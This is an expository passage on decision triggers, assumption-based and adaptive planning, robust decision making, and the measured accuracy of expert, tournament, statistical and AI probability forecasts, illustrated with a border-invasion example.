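The commander's staff can now estimate the chance of invasion every morning, but the estimate is useful only if it could change what somebody does. If the army would stay in barracks at both 10% and 40%, the staff could stop calculating it.

A trigger is a level of an indicator, or of a probability, at which someone takes a prepared action or reopens a plan. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2020) places the trigger between a signal and a threshold. The signal alerts coastal planners that a decision is coming, the trigger is the point at which they must decide, and the threshold is the point at which they need new defences. The trigger has to come early enough for them to finish the work before the threshold. The action can be modest. In an example from the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions, a set change at the tide gauge in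 Monterey, California, would trigger a study of the hazards at vulnerable sites.

### Setting a trigger

Under the cost-loss rule, the commander should prepare once the chance of invasion passes 5%, but the rule ignores time. Mobilising takes ten days, so a report of blood supplies at the field hospitals comes too late. Bridging units leave their bases two weeks before an invasion, which gives the staff four days to spot the move, report it and get a decision. If cloud hid the bases for five days, this warning would also come too late.

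A commander who can wait may not need to act at 5%. Suppose the chance of invasion is 10%, mobilising costs 5, and being invaded without having mobilised costs 100. The commander can mobilise today or wait to see whether the bridging units move, which they do only before an invasion. If the staff always spotted the move in time, the commander would mobilise in one case in ten, and waiting would cost 0.5 on average. If the staff misses the move before a share q of invasions, waiting costs 0.1 × [100q + 5(1 − q)], or 0.5 + 9.5q, which is less than 5 as long as q is below about 47%. At a 30% chance of invasion, waiting costs 1.5 + 28.5q, so it is better only if the staff would miss fewer than about 12% of invasions. The 5% rule is therefore right for a commander who must decide today, but one who can wait also needs to know how reliable the later warning will be.

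*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on warnings of abrupt climate changes, says that users have to weigh the consequences of correct alarms, false alarms and missed events for each forecast horizon, and track how their possible responses change over time.

An action that the commander can reverse should have a lower trigger. Suppose that recalling only drivers and signallers costs 1 unit and cuts the time to mobilise from ten days to five. The blood report would then arrive in time, and if nothing happened the drivers and signallers could go home. The commander cannot undo a pre-emptive strike or quickly replace demolished border bridges, so striking first or demolishing the bridges needs much stronger evidence. The commander also needs a trigger for standing down that is lower than the one for calling up. Otherwise, an estimate that wavers between 4% and 6% would make the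 commander repeatedly call up reservists and send them home.

Indicators are noisy, so any trigger will sometimes lead to needless action and sometimes come too late. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, propose working out the expected cost of both errors for every possible trigger. In their illustration, a needless action costs $1 million and a missed one $2 million. With invented error rates, the calculation looks like this:

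| Trigger | Chance of acting when nothing has changed | Chance of not acting when something has | Total expected cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Low | 40% | 5% | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Middle | 15% | 15% | 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 |
| High | 5% | 50% | 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.05 |
| Never act | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

The middle trigger costs the least here. If no trigger kept both errors low, Raso and colleagues would look for a better indicator. If they found none, they would consider a fixed plan that is robust from the start, because an adaptive plan depends on noticing the change.

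### Assumption-Based Planning

A commander in a crisis knows which decision has to be made, but planners designing an army for thirty years ahead may not. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) recommends looking for the decision in the existing plan. Dewar and his colleagues developed the method at RAND for Army 21, an American exercise that had previously extrapolated trends.

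The planners begin by listing the assumptions about the future that underlie the plan. For Army 21, they read the draft of a new fighting concept called AirLand Battle-Future and questioned the officers who had written it. The two groups agreed on 23 assumptions. Eight were implicit, including one that the United States would at least roughly match any enemy in long-range weapons.

An assumption is important, in their sense, if the plan would have to change should the assumption prove false. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and spent a great deal preparing to do so, but this assumption was not important because the Army could have used the same concept alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would remain effective was important, because the Army could not have used the concept without them.

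Next the planners ask which important assumptions could fail within the planning period. To stop people extrapolating from the news, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after thirty years' sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job was. The questions showed what the experts thought might change, such as the United States' role as the world's policeman. The researchers matched the questions to the assumptions and used the matches to choose four assumptions to examine further. They admit that they had no systematic procedure for the matching.

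The third step is to define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate an assumption has become more or less vulnerable. Some are easy to find. For example, a rival that wanted to defeat American long-range weapons would have to demonstrate the technology before fielding it, and planners know roughly how long that takes. Signs that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman were much less clear. One peacekeeping mission would prove little, and a workshop of military experts found no single event that would settle the question.

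The planners then choose shaping actions, which protect an assumption or, if its failure would be welcome, help it fail. The main shaping action for the long-range weapons was research into defeating countermeasures to stealth and precision guidance. Finally, the planners choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for a failure it cannot prevent. To find these, workshop participants imagined a world in which the United Nations relied on regional armies and the US Army had little to do abroad. They redesigned the Army around a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work at home, and regular soldiers to train the reserves. They preferred this world to the present one, so they also looked for shaping actions that would bring it about.

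The border ministry's plan might assume its ally will arrive within days. Persuading the ally to station a battalion near the border is a shaping action, and storing enough ammunition to fight alone for a month is a hedge. The ministry cannot afford every action at once. Dewar and colleagues sort them by asking whether there would be warning that the assumption was failing. If the warning would come early enough to complete the action, the planners can wait. If there would be no warning, they can wait only if starting the action after the assumption failed would still help. If the ammunition takes two years to manufacture and the ally could change its mind in a month, the ministry cannot wait, because the ammunition would arrive too late to help.

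A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where the right response is to stand still and look fierce because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. Evacuating border towns early protects the residents but may persuade the neighbour that the ministry does not mean to defend the towns. Some hedges are therefore best prepared in secret or delayed until a signpost shows that deterrence is failing.

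Dewar and colleagues concede that following one plan over time cannot show that the method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They offer a weaker test, whether planners find the method useful, and say that Army planners did.

### Decision points in a military operation

Army staffs do something similar when planning for the next few days. In US and NATO doctrine, which share much of their vocabulary, intelligence officers first describe the courses of action open to the enemy and sketch on a map where its units would be at each stage. Where two courses would look different, they mark a named area of interest and assign a patrol, drone or radar to watch it. A decision point is a place and time at which the commander expects to make a key decision. Branches are alternative actions that the staff builds into the plan in case events take one of the expected turns.

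Suppose the enemy could attack up a northern or a southern valley, and the commander has one reserve brigade, which needs 12 hours to reach either. The enemy's road forks 20 hours' march from both valleys. If a patrol at the fork needs an hour to identify the column and report its direction, the commander has seven hours in which to decide. If the brigade needed 24 hours, the patrol's report would come too late. The staff would then have to watch for an earlier sign, such as bridging equipment turning north or south at a railway junction, or move the brigade closer.

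The decision determines where to look. A village that the enemy must pass through on either route isn't worth a patrol for this purpose, however many tanks are in it. Staffs also write branch plans beforehand because of the seven hours. If writing orders and arranging fuel for the move took eight hours, even a correct report from the fork would arrive too late.

The enemy may send a decoy column north, and the only reserve would be hard to recall once committed. The commander might therefore wait until the patrol sees bridging equipment before committing it, though waiting would use up some of the seven hours. Or the commander could send one battalion at once and keep the rest back.

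### Adaptive pathways

Water managers work backwards from decisions in the same way, over decades. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains the approach, known as Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Planners identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objectives, which they call its adaptation tipping point. They then map the sequences of measures that could follow. To find the latest date for deciding on the next measure, they count back from the tipping point by the time needed to study, approve and build that measure.

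The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, drains into the sea at low tide, and rising seas will shorten the time it can do so. Its managers can add sluices or pumps, or let the lake rise and build higher dikes. Each choice affects what they can do later and when they must next decide. London's Thames Estuary 2100 project has a similar map of decision points and indicators, chiefly sea level. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) applies a related idea to energy systems, finding the conditions under which a given strategy has the lowest regret.

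The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods and droughts, has a group of ten experts who watch for signals. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that how strong a signal needs to be should depend on the action. A weak signal may be enough to justify more research, but building a large dike normally requires a strong one. When the group warned that the sea might rise faster than the plan assumed, the programme commissioned further studies but did not change its building schedule. Signals close to the cause, such as global sea level, tend to come earlier than signals close to the harm, such as flood damage, but politicians may find flood damage more convincing.

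### Would the signal have come in time?

In an earlier study, Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015), in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation*, tested this for the Rhine. They simulated 20 versions of the river's flow from 2001 to 2100 without climate change, and 20 under each of two warming scenarios. A sign counted as a signal when its value in a warming run fell outside the range of all the runs without climate change. Under the warmer scenario, the signals came in these years:

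| Sign | In the first run | In half the runs | In all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow, July to October | 2003 | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days with flow below 1,200 m³/s | 2003 | 2029 | 2050 |
| Low flow expected once in ten years | 2020 | 2078 | 2096 |
| Days with flow above 6,000 m³/s | 2003 | 2043 | Not by 2100 |
| Peak flow expected once in ten years | 2016 | 2050 | Not by 2100 |

Average summer flow was the best indicator. The researchers judged that its signal would come in time for the next Dutch decisions, but that high-flow signals would probably come too late. People most want warning of extreme floods, but these are so rare and variable that a trend takes decades to show.

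Even the good result has weaknesses. The 2003 signals were probably due to chance, because two years of slight warming could hardly have changed the river. Under the milder scenario, none of the low-flow indicators gave a signal in as many as half the runs by 2100. The expected date of a signal also depends on the standard of proof. In 2018, Haasnoot and colleagues applied a conventional statistical test to the same summer average and expected a signal around 2035 to 2045, more than a decade later.

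The 2015 researchers also showed students and water professionals one simulated century of flows in 25-year stages and observed their responses. Almost nobody would have acted on the flows up to 2025 or 2050. By 2075 two large floods had occurred, and everyone wanted to act immediately. When the last 25 years passed without a flood, some participants concluded that they had acted too late or spent the money wrongly. In a session of a related game with analysts from the Delta Programme, one participant took fifty quiet years as proof that nothing was happening, shortly before two floods. These people had reason to know about long-term risk but still waited for floods before wanting to act. This suggests that managers need to agree in advance on both the signal and the action to take when it comes.

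A test on real data showed a similar problem. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) imagined that in 1985 the city of Niamey, on the Niger River, had adopted a plan to raise its levees if floods above 2,000 cubic metres per second became more frequent than once in 25 years. They tracked two indicators through the actual records to 2013. The 15-year average of the yearly peak flow began to rise in 1997 and passed its highest trigger in 2012. The largest flood of the previous 25 years stayed below its triggers until 2010 and was clearly above them by 2012. Raso and colleagues count both indicators as successes, although some uncertainty remained even then. They did not include the time needed to raise the levees. If the work took five years, a city that waited for the clear signal in 2012 would have been exposed until 2017.

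When an action takes decades, it may be too risky to wait for any signal. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise* (Hermans, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) recommends investigating whether useful early warnings of major instabilities in the climate system are possible at all. Defence ministries face the same problem with submarines and air-defence systems, which can take longer to order and build than a government takes to change its aims.

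### Robust decision making and its critics

Planners who cannot agree on probabilities cannot use expected cost to choose the first move of an adaptive plan. RAND researchers developed robust decision making to find plans that do acceptably well across many futures. Analysts use scenario discovery to search simulated futures for the conditions in which a candidate plan fails. They change the plan to deal with the worst failures, often by adding a signpost and a prepared response, and simulate it again. Decision-makers can then see how much performance each version gives up in ordinary futures in return for protection in bad ones.

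In his 2012 review of RAND's work on uncertainty, Paul Davis compares two strategies on a square whose sides represent two uncertain factors. Both succeed in the standard case, in one corner, but one also has a chance of success over much more of the square, and Davis calls that strategy more robust. He wants officials to demand hedges against wrong assumptions instead of settling for a best estimate with a list of assumptions.

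Critics argue that methods that compare strategies across many simulated futures rely on unstated probabilities. A strategy that succeeds in more of those futures is the better choice only if the additional ones are likely enough to matter. Suppose a defence ministry's plan A relies on an ally and costs 10 units if help arrives within 25 days, but 100 if it arrives later. Plan B, with larger stocks of ammunition, costs 25 either way. If analysts simulate delays of 1 to 28 days, plan A fails in 3 runs of 28 and costs about 20 on average, so it looks better. If they simulate 1 to 40 days, it fails in 15 runs of 40 and costs about 44, so plan B looks better. The analysts have changed only the range of delays, not the ally's reliability, and by averaging the runs they have treated every delay in that range as equally likely.

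Comparing regrets avoids the averaging, but the result still depends on which futures are included. Plan A's greatest regret is 75 and plan B's is 15, so the rule selects B. If we add a future in which saboteurs blow up the ammunition, so that plan B costs 110 and plan A costs 30, plan B's greatest regret becomes 80 and the rule selects A. Deciding whether that future is plausible enough to include requires a rough judgement of probability, which here determines the choice of plan.

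The methods described above also depend on probabilities. When a list of vulnerable assumptions grows too long, Dewar and colleagues tell planners to shorten it by risk, roughly importance times the probability of failure. They recommend avoiding this where possible, because planners might once have struck out the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely. Raso and colleagues' total cost adds the two kinds of error, which implicitly treats change and no change as equally likely. If the chance of change were only 10%, the expected cost of the middle trigger in the table would be 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.17. The high trigger would become the better choice, with an expected cost of about 0.15.

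Defenders of robust methods reply that the runs are meant to show where a plan fails and don't need to be averaged. Probability matters at the end, when choosing between plans. Plan B is better than plan A if the chance of the ally taking more than 25 days is above one in six. Like the commander's two staffs, ministers who put that chance at 30% and 60% need not settle their argument, because both estimates favour plan B. If one of them puts it at 5%, the disagreement affects the choice, but they at least know it is about how long the ally will take.

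This is a good answer when one or two uncertainties decide the matter. With six, the ministers would have to judge the chance of a complicated combination, which is about as hard as supplying the probabilities. The answer also does not settle which range to use, so analysts should state the range and show whether a wider one changes the result.

*Optimal dynamic climate adaptation pathways* (2024), a study of New York City, makes a different criticism of pathways, which is that planners rarely base them on thorough quantitative analysis, so the chosen sequence of projects may be strongly subjective. The study proposes combining statistics of extreme events with real options analysis, which puts a value on the freedom to wait, as the commander did with the bridging units. This method requires a probability model. A city can build one for floods from its tide records, but the ministry cannot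 build one for invasions.

### When the planner's own choice changes the odds

The commander needs separate probabilities of invasion with and without mobilisation. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes how Israel's foreign ministry tried to obtain such probabilities early in 1975. Zvi Lanir led the ministry's new research centre, and Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist at the Hebrew University. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, was mediating between Egypt and Israel. He had passed on the CIA's view that failed talks would have dire consequences. The foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted his own analysis.

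With Allon, they defined five outcomes that Israel could influence but not choose. The talks might succeed. They might fail, with the Americans blaming Egypt's unreasonable demands for itself, its unreasonable demands on behalf of other Arab states, or Israel's rigidity. Or the Americans might give up early without blaming anyone. Separately, the research team listed 22 events that might seriously worry a leader, such as all-out war with Syria or the loss of Iranian oil. Each had to be definite enough that a clairvoyant could say whether it would happen.

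Interviewers then asked 19 people how likely each event was to happen before the end of 1975 if the talks succeeded and if they failed, and whether the reason for failure mattered. The 19 were intelligence analysts from the ministry, academics, and officials who were not working on the talks. Each interview took about three hours, and the team finished them all in two days.

The report, under 2,000 words, listed 12 events as unaffected by the talks, seven as depending on whether they succeeded, and three as depending on why they failed. The main harm from failure was a higher chance of war, though respondents did not think war likely in either case. The analysts with access to secret intelligence gave much the same answers as everyone else.

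Neither reader cared much about the numbers. The ministry's director-general said of the effect on war with Syria, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." On the border commander's scale, where an invasion is a loss of 100 units, a rise of ten percentage points adds 10 units of expected loss, twice the cost of preparing. Allon politely called the probabilities interesting, but he found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments surprised him and made him think harder.

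Decades later, Lanir and Kahneman found a worse problem. The respondents had said that failure of the talks would raise the chance of war but not the chance that the governments of Jordan or Saudi Arabia would fall, though they would surely have agreed that a war would make those governments less stable. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that instead of judging how likely an event was if the talks failed, the respondents had answered the easier question of whether failure would directly cause it.

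The missing effect may have been small. Suppose failure raised the chance of war from 10% to 20%, and a government had a 30% chance of falling in a war and a 5% chance otherwise. Its overall chance of falling would rise from 7.5% to 10%. Someone answering in round numbers could easily miss that difference. But small indirect effects on many events can add up, and the report left them out.

To decide what to concede, Allon needed to know how much a concession would itself change the chance of war, including through indirect effects. The respondents were supposed to answer a slightly different question, which was how likely war would be if the talks failed. That probability would be high if Egypt had already decided on war, because it would then probably also have refused reasonable terms. An Israeli concession that rescued the talks would not necessarily have changed Egypt's decision. The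 commander has the same problem with mobilisation. Past crises in which armies mobilised may have ended in war more often because they were already more dangerous.

Lanir and Kahneman still recommend a short report on a few critical events, repeated at intervals, so that leaders can notice when an event's probability changes unexpectedly. They compare the report to the dials in a cockpit. They ran their own experiment only once, because Allon died suddenly and their lives changed.

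## How accurate single and probability forecasts are

The commander's 10% could come from a panel of experts, a forecasting tournament, a statistical model or an AI system. Researchers have scored the accuracy of all four, and those scores are the standard against which to judge scenarios. A ministry has little reason to give up probabilities on questions where they are accurate.

### Scoring a forecast

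The accuracy of probability forecasts is usually measured with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose armies mass on the border ten times, and one of the ten crises ends in invasion. A forecaster who said 10% every time scores 0.9² = 0.81 for the invasion and 0.1² = 0.01 for each of the other nine crises, an average of 0.09. One who always said 50% scores 0.25. One who always said 0% scores 0.10, which is only slightly worse than the first forecaster, but a commander who believed this forecast would never have prepared. Almost anyone can get a low score when an event is rare, so it is more useful to compare a forecaster with someone who always gives the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen.

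The forecaster who always said 10% was perfectly calibrated, because one in ten of those forecasts came true. But the crisis that ended in invasion got the same probability as the other nine. A forecaster who said 60% before the invasion and 5% before each of the other crises would score (0.16 + 9 × 0.0025) ÷ 10, or about 0.02. Researchers call the ability to separate cases in this way discrimination.

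A point forecast in effect puts 100% on one outcome, so it scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong. If the army goes home in seven crises out of ten, always forecasting that it will go home scores 0.30 on average. Forecasting a 70% chance each time scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21.

### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from people who advised or commented on politics for a living. His 2005 book covers 284 of them and about 82,000 forecasts. *Expert Political judgment*, a summary, explains that each participant usually divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election. Most had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years in their field. They barely did better than someone giving each outcome a one-third chance, but they beat Berkeley undergraduates. Neither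 years of experience nor forecasting in their own subject made a difference to accuracy.

Style of thinking did affect accuracy. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for forecasters who apply one big idea everywhere and "foxes" for those who piece together many small ideas and doubt them all. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs.

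The book is famous for a joke comparing experts to chimpanzees throwing darts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, says the experts were barely better at predicting than the chimps. Some reviewers said they were no better, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject this as an exaggeration in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The experts struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of base rates for things like changes of leader and economic growth.

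Most of the questions ran for one, three or five years. Accuracy fell as the date moved further away, for both specialists and generalists, and the rate of decline varied by region, period and subject. Tetlock had also asked a few questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, mainly as a side exercise. The last of these came due in 2022.

In 1988 and 1997, small groups of forecasters (13 and 34 people) had judged how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group had also judged 40 possible changes of border, through war, negotiation or secession. They worked fast, at roughly one country a minute. These are their average Brier scores:

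| Question and horizon | Share that happened | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
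| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column has an unfair advantage because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The nuclear experts still did better at 25 years, with a score half as large. They gave an average of 72% to the changes that happened over that time and 9% to those that didn't. The border specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to the rest, and people from outside the field did about as well.

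The nuclear result rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose fairly easy questions and that the period was calm. Still, it contradicts the view that forecasting politics beyond a few years is always futile. Nuclear proliferation may be easier to forecast than secession because an expert who knows which governments have a weapons programme, and which feel threatened enough to finish it, has most of the information needed, and nobody has an equally short list of factors for secession.

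People also tend to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who put the five-year chance at 10% or more gave a 25-year chance lower than this formula gives. That could be a mistake, or they could have expected the danger to fade.

The scoring rule favours people who dismiss catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the experts have the better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

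They recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Someone who gave 1% to an invasion that came would score 4.6, and someone who gave 10% would score 2.3. Their Brier scores would be similar, at 0.98 and 0.81, although the commander, whose threshold for preparing is 5%, would have prepared only on the 10% forecast.

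### The American tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a forecasting contest among five university teams. The questions were more tightly worded than Tetlock's early ones, and most came due within months. One from September 2011 asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that their own team, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. Its best method beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

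The method has three main parts. The team gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts. It put people in groups that shared information, and put the top 2% of each year, the "superforecasters", in groups together. Finally, it averaged the forecasts on a scale of odds and pushed the average away from 50% when the data showed that it was too cautious. If five people say 70%, each for a different reason, together they know more than any one of them. The team might then square the odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, or 84%. (It also trained some of the volunteers in an experiment.)

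The superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, which they would not have done if luck had put them in the top 2%. The strongest behavioural sign of a good forecaster was how often they updated their forecasts. Small differences in probability also mattered, as accuracy fell when the researchers rounded the superforecasters' numbers to the nearest 10%.

The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. That figure partly reflects easy forecasts, because the contest scored forecasts on every day a question was open, and many questions become easy in their last weeks. The margin over the control group is better evidence of skill, since both faced the same questions on the same days.

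### Intelligence agencies

Working analysts seldom have accuracy scores, because they tend to state probabilities in words and a Brier score can only be computed from numbers. Readers can also misunderstand the words. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought that the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean something better.

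One exception is a Canadian unit whose analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 of these forecasts against events. Calibration and discrimination were both very good, although many people had expected poor results after Tetlock's book. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating what would happen from what wouldn't.

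The forecasters' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called probable happened more often than the probabilities they gave. The underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those more important to policy. The researchers could correct much of it afterwards by moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, as the Good Judgment Project did with its averaged forecasts.

The Canadian analysts probably did better than Tetlock's experts partly because they largely chose what to forecast, in the course of their normal work, and many of their forecasts were easy. The study shows that their probabilities deserved trust, but not that their secret information or training was the reason, because nobody gave the same questions to outsiders or to a base-rate formula.

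### Statistical early warning

Governments have also paid for models that rank countries by their risk of instability. The best known came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics with US government funding, and was described by Goldstone and colleagues in 2010. It forecast civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead, using only a few variables: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities. Regime type was the strongest predictor. Partial democracies split into hostile factions were at the highest risk, while full autocracies appeared fairly stable.

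When the team tested the model on 1995 to 2004, it caught 86% of the onsets of instability. In the following decade it caught 35%. Suppose a warning staff watches the 32 riskiest of 160 countries, and two countries a year become unstable. A random list of 32 would catch 20% of the onsets. At 86%, the model's list catches one or two onsets a year, and about 30 of the 32 countries stay quiet. At 35%, it misses most onsets, and nearly all the countries on it are still false alarms.

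Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, investigated why the model's accuracy had declined. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies that the model rated as stable, did not account for the whole decline. The forces behind instability had changed, so a formula fitted to the Cold War and its aftermath no longer described them. The model's accuracy had also risen and fallen before, and the decade its developers happened to use as a test was the one in which it did best. A good result on one period of unseen data is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

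Newer systems update every month and forecast the amount of violence as well as its outbreak. ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for map squares about 55 kilometres across. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, publishes forecasts of battles and attacks for the coming months. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh forecast conflict from the topics of millions of newspaper articles.

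All of these models benefit from the persistence of violence, because a country at war this month will usually be at war next month. Mueller and Rauh call countries with no recent violence the hard problem. In these cases, which include the commander's quiet border, the model has little information to work with and a warning would be most useful.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. On its accuracy index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. In October 2026 Harford gave the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9, the best specialised AI system's as 68.8 and an ordinary person's as 62.8. General-purpose language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Someone who gave 68.9% to a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, which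 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10. The ordinary person's score is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.14.

The institute announced the tie in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. Chance could easily explain the difference between its scores and the superforecasters', and the same was true for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

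Half of the test's questions are generated from data series, such as economic statistics and ACLED's counts of violent events. AI systems had already caught up on these in May. The other half come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast single events.

The weak point is the human score, which dates from 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so a statistical adjustment has to correct for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team and sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are what make them good. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both points agree with the tournament's findings. It also says that few of the questions resemble those its clients ask;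 one, for example, was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

It is also unclear whether the AI models make their own forecasts or copy market prices. They can see the platforms' current prices, and forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), rechecked the scores in August and found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the list had done worse than the market price they were given. None had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters, which weakens the company's case as well.

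Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving people and programs the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 11.3 points a question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, the latter far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, the professionals were still slightly ahead, and four of them beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

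In September a bot won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In August, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had noted that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that bots could not compete. He regards such contests as closer to exhibition matches than strict tests. But he reports that a program can do a week of his research in half an hour, an advantage that should carry over to a warning staff. One program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

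The best programs and the best people now forecast ordinary questions about equally well. Many superforecasters think the programs are weaker where data are sparse and context matters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. That was a fair description of earlier systems, but it is mostly untested for current ones because the large comparisons contain few questions of that kind.

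### Questions that suit a forecast

Forecasts work best, whoever makes them, when the question looks only a short way ahead, when everyone would agree on the answer afterwards, and when similar events have happened often enough to supply a base rate. "Will the neighbour's army cross the frontier before the end of next month?" meets the first two conditions. The ministry's question about what military pressure it would face over five years does not meet the second, because people could disagree about what counts as pressure. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they did not word all their questions clearly enough to meet it either. When they rescored the disputed frontier between China and India as a change, the 25-year Brier scores for borders rose from 0.15 to 0.17.

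Forecasts also fail when the world stops resembling the period that supplied the base rate, as it did for the instability model. Progress in AI is the clearest current example. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and machine forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss would prove little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction show that the forecasters are poorly calibrated.

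Conditional questions, such as how likely an invasion is if the commander mobilises, are harder still. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

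Even a perfect conditional forecast would not isolate the effect of the decision, which was also a problem in the Israeli experiment of 1975. Nobody can check a causal forecast against real events, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers are therefore trying a strategy game, Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

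For rare events, a forecasting record takes too long to build. Suppose one staff always puts the chance of invasion at 5% when an army masses, and another at 10%. After twenty crises without an invasion, the evidence favours the lower figure by only about 3 to 1, because that outcome would occur 36% of the time if the true chance were 5% and 12% of the time if it were 10%. On one border, twenty crises could take centuries. The staffs could pool the records of many borders, but only by assuming that the same forces work on all of them and will continue to do so. The instability model failed when that assumption stopped being true.

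## Experiments on scenarios and structured techniques

Researchers can score probability forecasts against events, but most organisations that use scenarios have never compared them with anything. In a fair test of a method, two similar groups work on the same questions, and someone other than the participants decides which group uses the method. Only a few studies come close to this, and most of those test only one part of the procedure, such as writing the stories or weighing the evidence.

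### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

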